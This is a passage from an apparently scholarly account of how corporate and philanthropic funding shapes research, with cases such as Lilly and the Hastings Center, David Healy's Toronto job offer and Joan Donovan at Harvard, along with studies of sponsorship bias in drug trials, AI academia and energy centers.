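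Shortly afterwards Lilly withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, the largest the Hastings Center received from any company. According to Elliott, Lilly gave the special issue as its reason and was especially critical of Healy's article. Elliott had helped organize the issue and was not a neutral source, but his main critic repeats this account without disputing it.

Lilly punished the center only after the editors had published the articles, and no evidence has emerged that they chose later articles to win Lilly back. Lilly also broke no promise, since a donor who gives annually can stop at any time. Elliott reported that some bioethicists were encouraged that the editors had ignored the risk, while others thought funders would eventually win if editors faced this choice often enough. Lilly's letter may also have made other centers aware that criticism could cost them funding, though nobody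 has shown that any of them changed course because of it.

### The Toronto job

By then Healy was preparing to move to Canada. The Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, a mainly publicly funded psychiatric institution affiliated with the University of Toronto, had recruited him to run its mood disorders program, and the university was to make him a professor. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, dates the offer to May 2000. The Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Academic Freedom in Jeopardy at Toronto* dates his acceptance to that September, but Healy's own account, *In the Grip of the Python* (2003), dates it to early 2000.

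On November 30 Healy gave a lecture at the Toronto center on the history of psychiatric drugs. He mentioned the risk of suicide on Prozac and suggested that drug companies, like tobacco companies, might be avoiding research that would reveal hazards. The audience rated him highest for content among the nine presenters and panels. The following Wednesday David Goldbloom, the center's physician-in-chief, withdrew the job offer by e-mail. He wrote that Healy's approach was not "compatible with the goals for development of the academic and clinical resource", and that the lecture had "solidified" this view.

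Lilly had given more than $1.5 million to the center's $10 million building and equipment campaign and had recently funded $1.3 million of research there. The program that Healy was to direct got 52 percent of its money from companies, according to Elliott. Many people who read the e-mail inferred that the center feared losing this income.

The center's chief executive, Paul Garfinkel, told Times Higher Education that the center had never made or withdrawn an offer "on the basis of any outside donor". He told CMAJ that Healy had "expressed extreme views incompatible with scientific evidence", and wrote to staff that the lecture had shocked so many of Healy's future colleagues that he would not have their respect. The university's president denied that Lilly had applied pressure and said the decision belonged to the center, which was paying for the post.

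This explanation is plausible, because a clinic director has to lead doctors who prescribe the drugs he criticizes, and some of them may have honestly thought him wrong. But Goldbloom conceded that Healy's views on Prozac were well known when the center offered him the job, so the center had to argue that they had since become more extreme. Healy replied that he had said the same since 1991, and that his Hastings article had already made most of the claims the center now objected to. Garfinkel had neither attended the lecture nor heard a recording. A few days later Healy gave almost the same lecture at Cornell, where he says it was well received.

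Other psychiatrists may have influenced the decision more than Lilly did. Charles Nemeroff, the chairman of psychiatry at Emory University, also spoke at the Toronto meeting. According to Healy, a lawyer for Nemeroff later confirmed that members of the Toronto department had consulted Nemeroff that day and that he had given his opinion. Elliott quoted a psychiatrist who thought doctors feared drug companies as bookies fear the mob, so no company would need to threaten them. That could explain what happened in Toronto, but it is hard to test, because Lilly's silence would count as evidence for it.

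Healy sued the university and the center for more than $9 million in September 2001, and they settled the following April. The university confirmed that it would make him a visiting professor, and CAUT's *'A Complete Vindication' for David Healy* presented the result as a victory. TES's *Toronto settles in academic freedom battle* (2002) reported that Healy had accepted assurances that drug companies played no role in the decision, but the CAUT article did not mention those assurances. Healy had earlier written to Goldbloom that the most likely explanation was that "considerable pressure was brought to bear on you", though he said he had never claimed that anyone from Lilly contacted the center.

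The teachers' association had a better argument that did not depend on Lilly. It accepted that the company might have had no part in the decision, but objected that the center had taken away a senior scholar's job because of what he said in an academic talk. The e-mail supports this charge. Whether an official worried about a donor matters a great deal for a history of company money, but it does not affect whether the center treated Healy fairly.

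### Coyne's rebuttal

James Coyne, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Elliott and others had turned Healy into a martyr by leaving out his financial interests. Healy had been an expert witness for families suing Lilly and other makers of antidepressants, and Coyne's *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005) showed that the *Hastings Center Report* had not told its readers. The journal's editor, Gregory Kaebnick, agreed in a private exchange that it should have disclosed the conflict. He said the episode had prompted the journal's new policy of asking authors about such interests, but the journal did not tell readers this. Kaebnick also said the conflict would not have disqualified the article.

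Elliott did not hide Healy's court work, since he had mentioned it in his 2001 article. His reply to Coyne was weaker. He wrote that neither the Hastings article nor the Toronto lecture was about Prozac and suicide. That fairly describes their main subjects, but Healy had raised the risk of suicide in both.

Coyne's most surprising evidence concerned Healy's ties to a rival company, Pharmacia, which made the antidepressant reboxetine. Healy had taken money from Pharmacia and had promoted reboxetine's advantages over Prozac and similar drugs in several papers that did not disclose the connection. He later said that Toronto first approached him at a meeting sponsored by Pharmacia, and that his links to the company "may well have looked attractive" to the university. So company money may have helped him get the job, whatever part it played in his losing it. The center's letter to Healy in April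 2001 also accused him of a conflict of interest over reboxetine.

Coyne also suggested that a lucrative arrangement involving Healy and Pharmacia had gone wrong, and that Healy lost his usefulness when American regulators rejected reboxetine. The dates do not fit well, because the regulators rejected the drug in May 2001, five months after Toronto withdrew Healy's job offer. Their earlier request for more trials might already have hurt Pharmacia's prospects, but Coyne offered no document linking the company to Toronto's decision. His theory rests on the same kind of inference as the theory about Lilly.

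His criticism of Healy's science was better founded. Healy had given reboxetine and a drug of Prozac's type to twenty healthy volunteers, and two became suicidal on the Prozac-type drug. The study had no placebo group, and the volunteers, who worked at a hospital where Healy had authority, probably knew his views. A federal judge later excluded Healy's testimony in a suit against Pfizer, finding "glaring and overwhelming" flaws in his method. This does not establish why the Toronto center acted in 2000, but it makes it more plausible that some of Healy's prospective colleagues had scientific objections.

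The rebuttal changes our view of the Hastings episode less. Lilly still stopped funding the Hastings Center because of what its journal had published. But the company was also reacting to an article by a man who testified against it in court, which the journal had not told its readers.

Coyne also thought critics of industry gave too little attention to government money. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not let grantees use its injury-prevention funds to promote gun control, and researchers who studied safer drug use rather than abstinence risked losing federal support. Coyne's own grants, worth several million dollars, came mostly from federal agencies. His examples fit the history of bioethics, where Congress decided much of what the first national commission studied.

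### Influence before publication

Healy also described a company's attempt to shape a paper before publication. A medical communications firm organizing a meeting for the drug company Wyeth offered to write his contribution and later sent a draft. He and a colleague added a favorable mention of a competing drug and a warning based on the volunteer study. The final version omitted the warning and ended with a sentence favoring Wyeth's drug. Healy attributed that sentence to a senior figure at the Toronto center and withdrew his name from the paper. This is only his account, and it concerns drug research rather than ethics, but it shows how a company could influence an article without anyone threatening a job.

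In another Toronto case, a company's threat did change what a university did. Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs, promised the University of Toronto about US$13 million for molecular biology, then threatened to withdraw the gift unless the university's president lobbied the federal government to change its drug patent rules. Elliott reported that the president did so and had to apologize publicly when the story broke. Apotex wanted political help rather than a research finding, but this is stronger evidence of a company directing a university than anything in the Healy case.

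In bioethics itself, companies mostly funded work on questions that already worried them. Elliott (2005), in *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?*, pointed to a paper on recruiting homeless people for research, funded by Lilly, and one on the ethics of stem cell research, funded by the biotechnology company Geron. Makers of antidepressants had funded a paper on when trials of these drugs may use placebos. The authors disclosed the support. These examples are good evidence of agenda-setting, since companies chose which ethical questions about their own business to fund. They do not show that the companies chose the answers, and whether funding tends to change results is a statistical question that single cases cannot settle.

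The Pennsylvania center went further in one project, a code of ethics for the agricultural biotechnology industry. Dow, DuPont and Monsanto paid for it, and industry officials sat on the committee that wrote it. There was a practical reason to include the companies, since a voluntary code has little chance of working if they will not follow it. But including them also let them help write the standards by which others would judge them, without anyone having to be punished afterwards.

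### Who disclosed what

In 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group that takes no corporate or government money, surveyed 89 bioethics organizations to see how they handled such ties. Only one, the Pennsylvania center, had a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website. Of 53 bioethics journals, two had published requirements for authors to disclose conflicts. Virginia Sharpe, who ran the project and had been deputy director of the Hastings Center, wrote to more than 125 organizations and journals to urge them to do better.

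The survey counted only published policies, so it missed any internal rules. Many of the 89 organizations may have had no company money and no pressing reason to write a policy, though the Pennsylvania center needed one more than most. Even so, a field that had spent a decade advising doctors and scientists on conflicts of interest had published few policies on its own. Callahan of the Hastings Center told the New York Times that this was a "semi-scandalous situation for my field".

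Two professional societies set up a task force on private consulting, which published guidelines in the *Hastings Center Report* in June 2002 without the societies' endorsement. Its ten members approved of paid consulting for companies. Eight of them acknowledged having done ethically controversial work of this kind, but they declined to name their clients or fees, although the journal's new policy called for disclosure. Elliott noted in the *London Review of Books* that the societies' presidents had been working for Geron and the biotechnology company DNA Sciences at the time.

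### Elliott and the case for managed consulting

Elliott thought that bioethicists should have no financial interest in the companies they assess, whether or not the money had corrupted anyone. A policeman who takes money to ignore a speeding driver has taken a bribe even if he then writes the ticket. Similarly, Elliott argued, a judge cannot take pay from one side's lawyers, however fair the verdicts, because people would stop trusting the courts. He thought that bioethicists had a similar public role.

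Elliott also thought that nobody could check ethics consultants' work. Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics program at the Wharton School, had compared them to outside accountants, who are paid by the firms they audit but need a reputation for honesty. Elliott replied that an accountant who hides false figures can be caught, whereas ethicists disagree for many legitimate reasons. When a consultant comes to share a client's view, outsiders cannot tell whether arguments or money persuaded the consultant. He said ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs", since a company can display them to its critics. He did not think disclosing the payments would help much, because it would make them seem normal.

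Caplan thought that conflicts could be managed, much as newspapers report fairly on companies that buy advertising, and that bioethics received too little company money. Companies did much of the most controversial science, he argued, and ethicists who stayed away would not learn about it. He saw no reason for ethicists to advise wealthy firms for free. Ronald Green, a Dartmouth professor who chaired the ethics board of the biotechnology company Advanced Cell Technology, said that the company listened to the board's advice. He still feared that company funding could "reduce the critical edge of the field".

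Glenn McGee, a researcher at the Pennsylvania center, had resigned from the same board in October 2000 after learning that the company was cloning endangered animals without having told its members. He said the company had used him. His experience suggests a limit to managed consulting, since an adviser can only criticize what a client reveals. Yet Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]*, an unsigned 2005 reply to Elliott, apparently by McGee, defended industry funding. It accused Elliott of listing donors without reading the papers they had paid for, and argued that drug money reached almost every medical school, including the one that paid Elliott. It described political money on the religious right as the bigger threat.

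Elliott wrote in 2002 that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticized the industry that funded it. At least two possible counterexamples exist. Researchers at the Pennsylvania center, which took money from the Icelandic genetics company deCODE, told Boyce in 2001 that they were about to publish findings critical of the company's work. According to the Bioethics Today reply, the *American Journal of Bioethics* later published a Pfizer-funded study which found that drug companies' gifts to doctors were widespread and unethical. Two examples, one of them described by an interested party, don't show how often this happened, but they are evidence against the idea that company-funded research always favors the funder.

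Caplan's rules could protect a consultant's freedom to disagree with a company, but could not make the company hire someone who would. *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations* (Rasmussen, 2006) explains that a company can read the published literature and hire an ethicist who already agrees with it. The ethicist then gives an honest opinion and may never learn why the company chose them. Rasmussen doubted that outright fraud was likely, because a favorable opinion is probably not worth the scandal if the public finds out. She was less sure what to do about selection, since hiring opponents instead would mostly produce disagreement.

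The argument continued for years between much the same parties. In 2012 a University of Pennsylvania researcher received a two-year, $100,000 Pfizer fellowship to study ethical issues, including conflicts of interest. BioEdge reported that Elliott attacked the fellowship in the Chronicle of Higher Education.

### Harvard and the Facebook documents

Harvard's fiercest dispute over a technology company's influence arose outside the Berkman Center, at the Kennedy School of Government. Joan Donovan, a sociologist who studied online misinformation, ran a project at the school's Shorenstein Center on media and politics from December 2018. She says she never took money or data from social media companies for her research. She complained that she had lost the project because of a gift to another part of Harvard.

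In October 2021 Donovan obtained internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked, and proposed a public archive of them. Late that month she discussed them at a meeting of the Kennedy School's Dean's Council, which raises money for the school. By her account, Elliot Schrage, a council member and Facebook's former head of communications, took over the discussion and accused her of misreading the documents. On December 7 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, founded by Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, committed $500 million to a Harvard center for artificial intelligence.

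The dean, Douglas Elmendorf, told Donovan in August 2022 that he was closing her project. She says he froze her hiring and fundraising and told her she did not have academic freedom. Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* quoted an e-mail, apparently from him, about a decision on "not raising the profile" of her projects. Elmendorf had been an undergraduate adviser to Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, and had attended her wedding four days before he moved to close the project, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The project ended in August 2023, and Donovan left for Boston University.

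That November her lawyers sent Harvard, the U.S. Department of Education and the Massachusetts attorney general a 248-page complaint, Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), alleging that the school had acted to protect donors with ties to Meta. The order of events, the size of the gift and the friendship with Sandberg are well documented. The claim that donor ties motivated the school's actions is an inference, and no published document shows Meta or the Zuckerbergs asking for anything.

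Harvard denied any donor influence. The Kennedy School said that a faculty member must lead every research project, and that it had tried and failed to find one for Joan Donovan's, according to *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (Montgomery, 2023). Donovan answered that nobody had told her about this rule when Harvard hired her, and that the university often made exceptions. The school also said that it had not fired her and had given the project more than a year to wind down. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied involvement, according to the encyclopedia entry *Joan Donovan*.

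Some of the evidence counts against Donovan's explanation. None of the $500 million went to the Kennedy School. The archive of Facebook documents went ahead without her under Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who had jointly led Donovan's project. Sweeney called the complaint self-serving and full of falsehoods, and said she had been in charge of the archive from the start. She had let Meta review it for security and privacy problems before it opened, but her team decided which redactions to accept. A dean who wanted to protect Meta would probably have stopped the archive first. The e-mail about the project's profile is harder to interpret, since a school might not want to promote a project it had decided to close.

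The head of Whistleblower Aid, which represented Donovan, said that the outcome was the same whether Harvard had acted on Facebook's instructions or on its own initiative to protect the company (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That argument covers the possibility that the dean anticipated a donor's wishes, but it still assumes that he was thinking of Facebook, which would be wrong if his real reason was the rule about faculty leadership.

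Because Donovan was a staff member, the closure was easy in either case. Elmendorf told Montgomery that deciding which projects to pursue and what money to seek was part of the faculty's academic freedom. Donovan had raised millions of dollars, but she was not a professor, and the money stayed at Harvard when she left. Her next post, in Boston, was on the tenure track.

A June 2024 investigation by the Chronicle of Higher Education questioned several of her claims, including her account of the Dean's Council meeting, according to *Leading Misinformation Expert Accused of Misinformation* (2024) on the conservative news site Hot Air. Neither the Department of Education nor the Massachusetts attorney general appears to have published a finding on her complaint.

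## Does funding change researchers' findings, or mainly their questions?

Lilly's break with the Hastings Center shows that a company may punish a center for what it publishes, but one dispute can't show how often money changes research. Scholars estimate that by comparing many studies, researchers or institutions with different funders. Their best evidence comes from medicine, where trials tend to favor a drug when its maker funds them. Evidence that funders influence the choice of questions comes from more fields but is weaker, partly because nobody can count the studies that researchers never began. Very little of this work concerns university centers that depend on philanthropy.

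### Drug trials

Any effect of funding on findings is relatively easy to measure in drug trials, because they test narrow questions, such as whether one treatment works better than another. The most useful summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

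Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a plausible range of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The overall conclusions of company-sponsored studies favored the product 1.34 times as often, though the reviewers rated this evidence low-quality.

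Only four papers had looked at harmful side effects, too few to show whether favorable results were more or less common in company-sponsored studies. Those studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which drug. So the flaws that standard checks look for don't explain why company-sponsored studies had more favorable results overall. The reviewers also found that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their results less often. This finding rests on six papers, but it is a warning for ethics and policy centers, where most of the work is interpretation.

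A company might also get better results because it pays for trials of drugs that it has good reason to think will win. The economist Tamar Oostrom got around this problem by studying psychiatric drugs, which researchers often test against each other in several trials with different sponsors. Suppose the makers of two antidepressants each pay for a trial comparing the two drugs. If each maker's drug does better in its own trial, the quality of the drugs can't be the reason, because both trials test the same drugs.

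Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that a drug appeared substantially more effective when its maker paid for the trial. The observable features of the trials did not explain the gap, but publication bias, in which favorable results are published more often than unfavorable ones, was important. Oostrom thinks that requiring researchers to register trials in advance may overcome this bias. The study is strong evidence that company money changes a field's published findings. It also suggests that much of the change can happen without anyone falsifying a result, because a company can simply not publish its disappointing trials.

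### Which questions companies pay for

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney studied an earlier stage, when researchers decide what to ask. They reviewed 36 articles about industries that included tobacco, drugs, food, mining and alcohol. In 19, researchers counted topics by sponsor and found that companies favored work on products and activities they could sell. In the 10 that used surveys or interviews, scientists generally knew that a sponsor might affect their priorities. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) presented the review as evidence that companies draw attention away from the questions that matter most for public health.

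The counts support a weaker claim than that. Food companies can be expected to fund research on food ingredients, and their money may add to the total amount of research without displacing any. Showing displacement would require knowing what the same scientists would have studied without that money.

The other seven articles drew on companies' internal documents, which are better evidence of intent. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) retells the best-known case. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up a council that promised to pay independent scientists to study smoking and health. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals based on the premise that smoking was dangerous.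 They instead funded basic cancer research and studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Much of this research was good, and the scientists didn't have to reach any particular conclusion about cigarettes. The companies benefited from the choice of topics and from their association with universities, which they cited to a Mississippi jury in 1990 as proof of their social responsibility. The public learned their motives only through litigation in the 1990s. Few other funders have had to open their files in this way.

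*Whose shoulders is health research standing on*, a study of the biomedical research agenda, reports that some scholars found that ties to industry pulled academic agendas toward private needs, while others found no significant skew. It criticizes both groups for relying on case studies or researchers' own accounts, because researchers may not notice the pressures on them. The same caution applies to LeRoy Walters's recollection that he felt free to reach his own conclusions for the federal bioethics commission.

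### Nuclear policy analysts

*No such thing as a free donation*, by Egeland and Pelopidas, examined the donors of 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy and defense think tanks. Fifty-eight percent listed money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and 91 percent listed money from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. The paper reports that effectively all the think tanks had money from at least one of these sources, although its percentages imply 42 of the 45.

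This count is less striking than it sounds. Egeland and Pelopidas treated every NATO member as an interested government, so a grant from Norway's foreign ministry qualified. Almost every think tank took such money, so there was no group without it for comparison.

In 2020 and 2021 they interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One had resigned after a director canceled a research project and, by the analyst's account, blamed pressure from its main funder. A manager at a defense contractor said the company gave grants partly in the hope that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. Funders rarely admit this. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry described the power to refuse future money as the ministry's main deterrent.

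Direct censorship was fairly rare in these accounts. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that funders had more influence through "perspective filtering", in which money favors some views and questions over others before any writing begins. One analyst said that no funder would pay for work that questioned nuclear deterrence. That fits the complaint that arms control centers neglected abolition, although MacArthur's later network on rethinking deterrence is at least a partial exception.

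Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed thirteen people, some of whom they found through other interviewees, so their study can't show how common any of this is. They chose think tanks partly because universities disclose less about their donors, but think tank analysts seldom have tenure, and professors might behave differently. They did not study funders who support disarmament, which they believed gave very little, so we don't know from this study whether analysts with money from those funders also censor themselves.

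### Technology companies and AI researchers

The best-known figures for AI come from the paper that retold the tobacco story. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla wanted to know how many academics had taken money from large technology companies. They listed 267 research professors in computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, and searched their websites for grants or awards from fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

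| Professors | Company money | None listed | Unknown | Share with money, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The headline figure of 52 percent is uncertain because it leaves out the 118 professors in the "unknown" column. If none of them had taken company money, the true share would be 29 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 73 percent. Counting past jobs, internships and graduate fellowships as well raises the share to 84 percent of those known. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeats this wider count as showing that the large majority of academic computer scientists have had such ties. That goes too far, because the count covers four elite universities, and only 47 percent of all professors there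 have known ties.

The table also shows, though the Abdallas don't stress it, that professors who had written about AI ethics were no more likely to have taken company money than AI professors in general. If companies were seeking out ethicists to win them over, we would expect ethicists to be funded more often. Companies may have funded AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics. The money could still have affected what they wrote, but the Abdallas counted who received it and did not compare the content of funded and unfunded papers. They also say they can't prove any intention to influence academics.

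Such a comparison would be easier if computer scientists disclosed their funding as nutrition researchers do. Fabbri, Chartres and Bero's *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* found that 95 percent of 121 long-term studies on diet and obesity named their source of funding. This lets researchers match each paper's funding with its topic, whereas the Abdallas could only match funding with a person, who had sometimes received it years before the paper in question.

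Companies can also influence a field without giving grants, by making the tools that everyone uses. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-four had at least one author at a company. Eighty-seven used a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large body of text, and companies had made nearly all of those models. Academics relied on pre-trained models about as much as anyone else, using them in 43 of the 50 papers with only academic authors. Companies contributed to 13.3 percent of the field's papers that year, but to more than three times that share of the models, datasets and benchmark scores that the sampled papers relied on.

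This makes it likely that companies' decisions about what to build affect what academics can study. But Aitken and colleagues say they have not proved capture, since scholars may use a company's model because it's good. Academics in the sample also kept some interests of their own. Eleven of their 50 papers analyzed how existing systems work, which needs little computing power, compared with five of the 44 papers with company authors. Aitken and colleagues also cite 2005 research by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with industry money published more and could examine more novel topics.

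### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Funders can change a field's conclusions without changing any researcher's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with an example from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists thought that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard warned that the drugs could be dangerous and tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others tested whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

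Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick test, and chose Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. With this money the researchers published a great deal, and some later wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. When one of them, a cardiologist named Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies canceled his contracts. The quick test became standard, even among scientists without company funding. Then, in 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

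In 1978, before he worked with industry, Morganroth recommended much the same method as he did in 1986. Holman and Bruner therefore think the companies picked him for his views and did not have to change them. Two papers by one scientist are weak evidence, but comparing a person's work before and after the funding is the right kind of test. Hellegers passes a similar test, since he was writing about contraception and the fetus before the Kennedys funded Georgetown.

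Holman and Bruner then tested the idea in a computer simulation. Twenty simulated scientists study two treatments, one that works 50 percent of the time and one that works 45 percent of the time. Their methods differ, and some tend to overrate the worse treatment. All of them update their beliefs rationally based on their own and their colleagues' results. A company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra trials by the scientists whose methods favor it. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and the replacement learns a method from one of the others, most often a productive one. The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. When all the scientists used the same method, the company gained no such influence, because it could not choose scientists whose methods favored its treatment more than others' did.

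Here is a simpler version with invented numbers. Thirty researchers study a drug that does not save lives. Fifteen use a quick test, and 70 percent of their studies favor the drug. The other fifteen count deaths, and 20 percent of their studies favor it. Each researcher publishes ten studies per round at first. Then a company starts funding the researchers who use the quick test, and each of them can publish twenty. After each round everyone retires, and the new generation adopts the two methods in proportion to the number of studies published with each.

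| Round | Quick testers | Death counters | Quick-test studies | Death-count studies | Studies favoring the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 15 | 15 | 150 | 150 | 45% |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 300 | 150 | 53% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 400 | 100 | 60% |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 480 | 60 | 64% |

In the first round the quick testers publish 300 of the 450 studies, or two-thirds, so they train two-thirds of the next generation. In the second round they publish four-fifths of the studies. No researcher has changed a method or a conclusion, and the company has never spoken to the death counters. Yet a doctor who counts papers would see the evidence turn in favor of a useless drug.

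In this example, findings and questions are hard to separate. The company paid only for a particular way of testing whether the drug works, but that changed what the field as a whole found. The example also shows how easily statistics on funding can mislead. The company's studies had favorable results three and a half times as often as the others, so someone comparing them might suspect that the money had corrupted the scientists, although it had not altered the result of any study.

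Real fields have more ways to correct errors than the invented example does. The 1989 trial overturned the consensus on the heart drugs, and researchers with company funding helped lead it. The example also leaves out scientists who change their methods when they see better evidence.

Holman and Bruner also added a public funder to their simulation. When it supported the most productive scientists, it made the bias worse, because company money had helped many of them become productive. In the example above, a foundation that funded anyone with at least fifteen studies would fund only quick testers. The community did much better when the funder ignored company-paid work in judging productivity.

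This arithmetic applies even if the biased funder is not a company and does not want a false answer. A foundation that sincerely prefers one approach to nuclear strategy or medical ethics could have the same effect through fellowships, because fellows go on to train students and edit journals. Philanthropic bias might even be harder to correct, since no large trial can settle whether a field has asked the right moral questions.

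### The price of a new topic

A donor who can't find people already working on a subject has to persuade others to switch. The economist Kyle Myers estimated the cost of this using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but it also sets money aside and calls for proposals on topics it chooses. Myers compared the text of these calls with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied.

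Moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or about an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an early draft of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small step. In Myers's illustration, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. The extra $1 million a year is more than twice the yearly income of a $10 million endowment.

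The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists applying for funding responded to larger sums, but far more to how closely a call resembled their past work. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These figures probably overstate what it costs to get ethics or policy researchers to change topics. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, while a philosopher mainly needs time to read. Walters, for example, moved from just war theory to fetal research in a few years. NIH staff also told Myers that they often used these calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so scientists may already have found the topics unattractive.

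Even so, the results help explain why donors often pay people who already share their interests, or young scholars who haven't yet settled on a subject. Steering research also doesn't necessarily lower its quality. Myers (2020) concluded in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost by attracting more productive scientists.

### The missing comparison

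If donors choose people who already agree with them, a difference between funded and unfunded scholars may reflect only that choice, not an effect of the money. Oostrom could separate the two because the same drugs appeared in trials with different sponsors. Researchers who study university centers have no such repeated experiment, and few have tried to find a substitute. Evidence is scarce even for oil and gas companies, which have paid for much university research on energy. Six researchers searched thousands of articles on industry funding and found only a handful of relevant ones, according to Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy*.

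Douglas Almond of Columbia University and two colleagues compared centers directly. They used software to rate the tone of more than a million sentences in reports from 26 energy centers at American, Canadian and British universities, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* reported that centers with fossil fuel money wrote more favorably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centers that depended less on such money did the reverse.

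Columbia's own energy center disputed this. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, argue that the evidence does not support the conclusion and that the software could not judge whether a sentence favored gas or renewables. A sentence about falling gas prices, for instance, may contain cheerful words without recommending gas. Bordoff is the center's founding director, so he has a stake in the argument, but anybody could check the objection about the software by reading a sample of sentences. In a summary of the dispute on the center's website, Bordoff and Heal also write that donors' contributions are general gifts that the center can spend as it chooses. Such terms limit a donor's control over individual projects, but they don't rule out the selection that Holman and Bruner describe.

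Given these objections, the energy study's design is more useful than its finding. Even with perfect measurement, the study could not show whether gas companies changed what the centers wrote or chose centers that already favored gas. That would require reports from before the funding arrived, or a group of similar centers that applied for it and narrowly missed out. Some foundations may have records of such centers in their files of rejected applications. The Ford Foundation probably has none for its arms control program, because it picked the universities itself.

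## Why did some centers outlast their founders while others shrank or closed?

In May 1977 the Ford Foundation gave Harvard $4 million to turn its arms control program into a permanent center at the Kennedy School of Government. Ford had supported the program since 1973 with temporary funding. In Kendall's student newspaper report, *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, the school's associate dean, Ira Jackson, said "the luxury of a permanent endowment" would free the program from government contract research, which he called "job shop" work, and from "soft" money that it had to win again every year.

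The $4 million gift was one of the largest in Harvard's history, but it was too small to support the center on its own. Even if Harvard had invested all of it, a 5 percent payout would have yielded only $200,000 a year, and some of the money was for expansion. The program had more than twenty fellows by its second year. Harvard kept asking foundations for more money, and part of MacArthur's grant in the 1980s went to the center's journal so that the endowment would not have to fund it.

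The gift may have helped as much by giving the center a secure place in the university. Jackson told The Harvard Crimson that the center would be a prototype, the first of six major research centers at the school. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, also thought it very important for the school to create several. Deans building a school around such centers had good reason to protect the first.

Twenty years later, after Ford had turned to other subjects, the Belfer family endowed the center again and it took their name. In the mid-2010s Robert and Renée Belfer and their son Laurence gave another $15 million, mostly to start cyber security work, according to Harvard University's *Gift to Belfer Center to launch Cyber Security Project*. The center said that the gift also created a New Initiatives Fund to keep its work "abreast of the times". The themes in the center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities*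 are technology, the international order and the energy transition. The Belfers have a personal reason to keep the center prominent because it carries their name, which was never true of Ford.

### What Cornell promised

In December 1978, the Ford Foundation tried to make Cornell's Peace Studies Program permanent by offering $500,000 for an endowment, on condition that Cornell add $250,000. Cornell also had to give the program $30,000 a year on top of the endowment's income and increase that amount over time. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted and told Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, that the university would look for further endowment as well.

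Ford's first grant had given the program $80,000 a year. With an assumed payout of 5 percent, the new arrangement compares as follows:

| Source of income | Yearly amount | Share of the first grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's first grant | $80,000 | 100% |
| Endowment of $750,000 alone | $37,500 | 47% |
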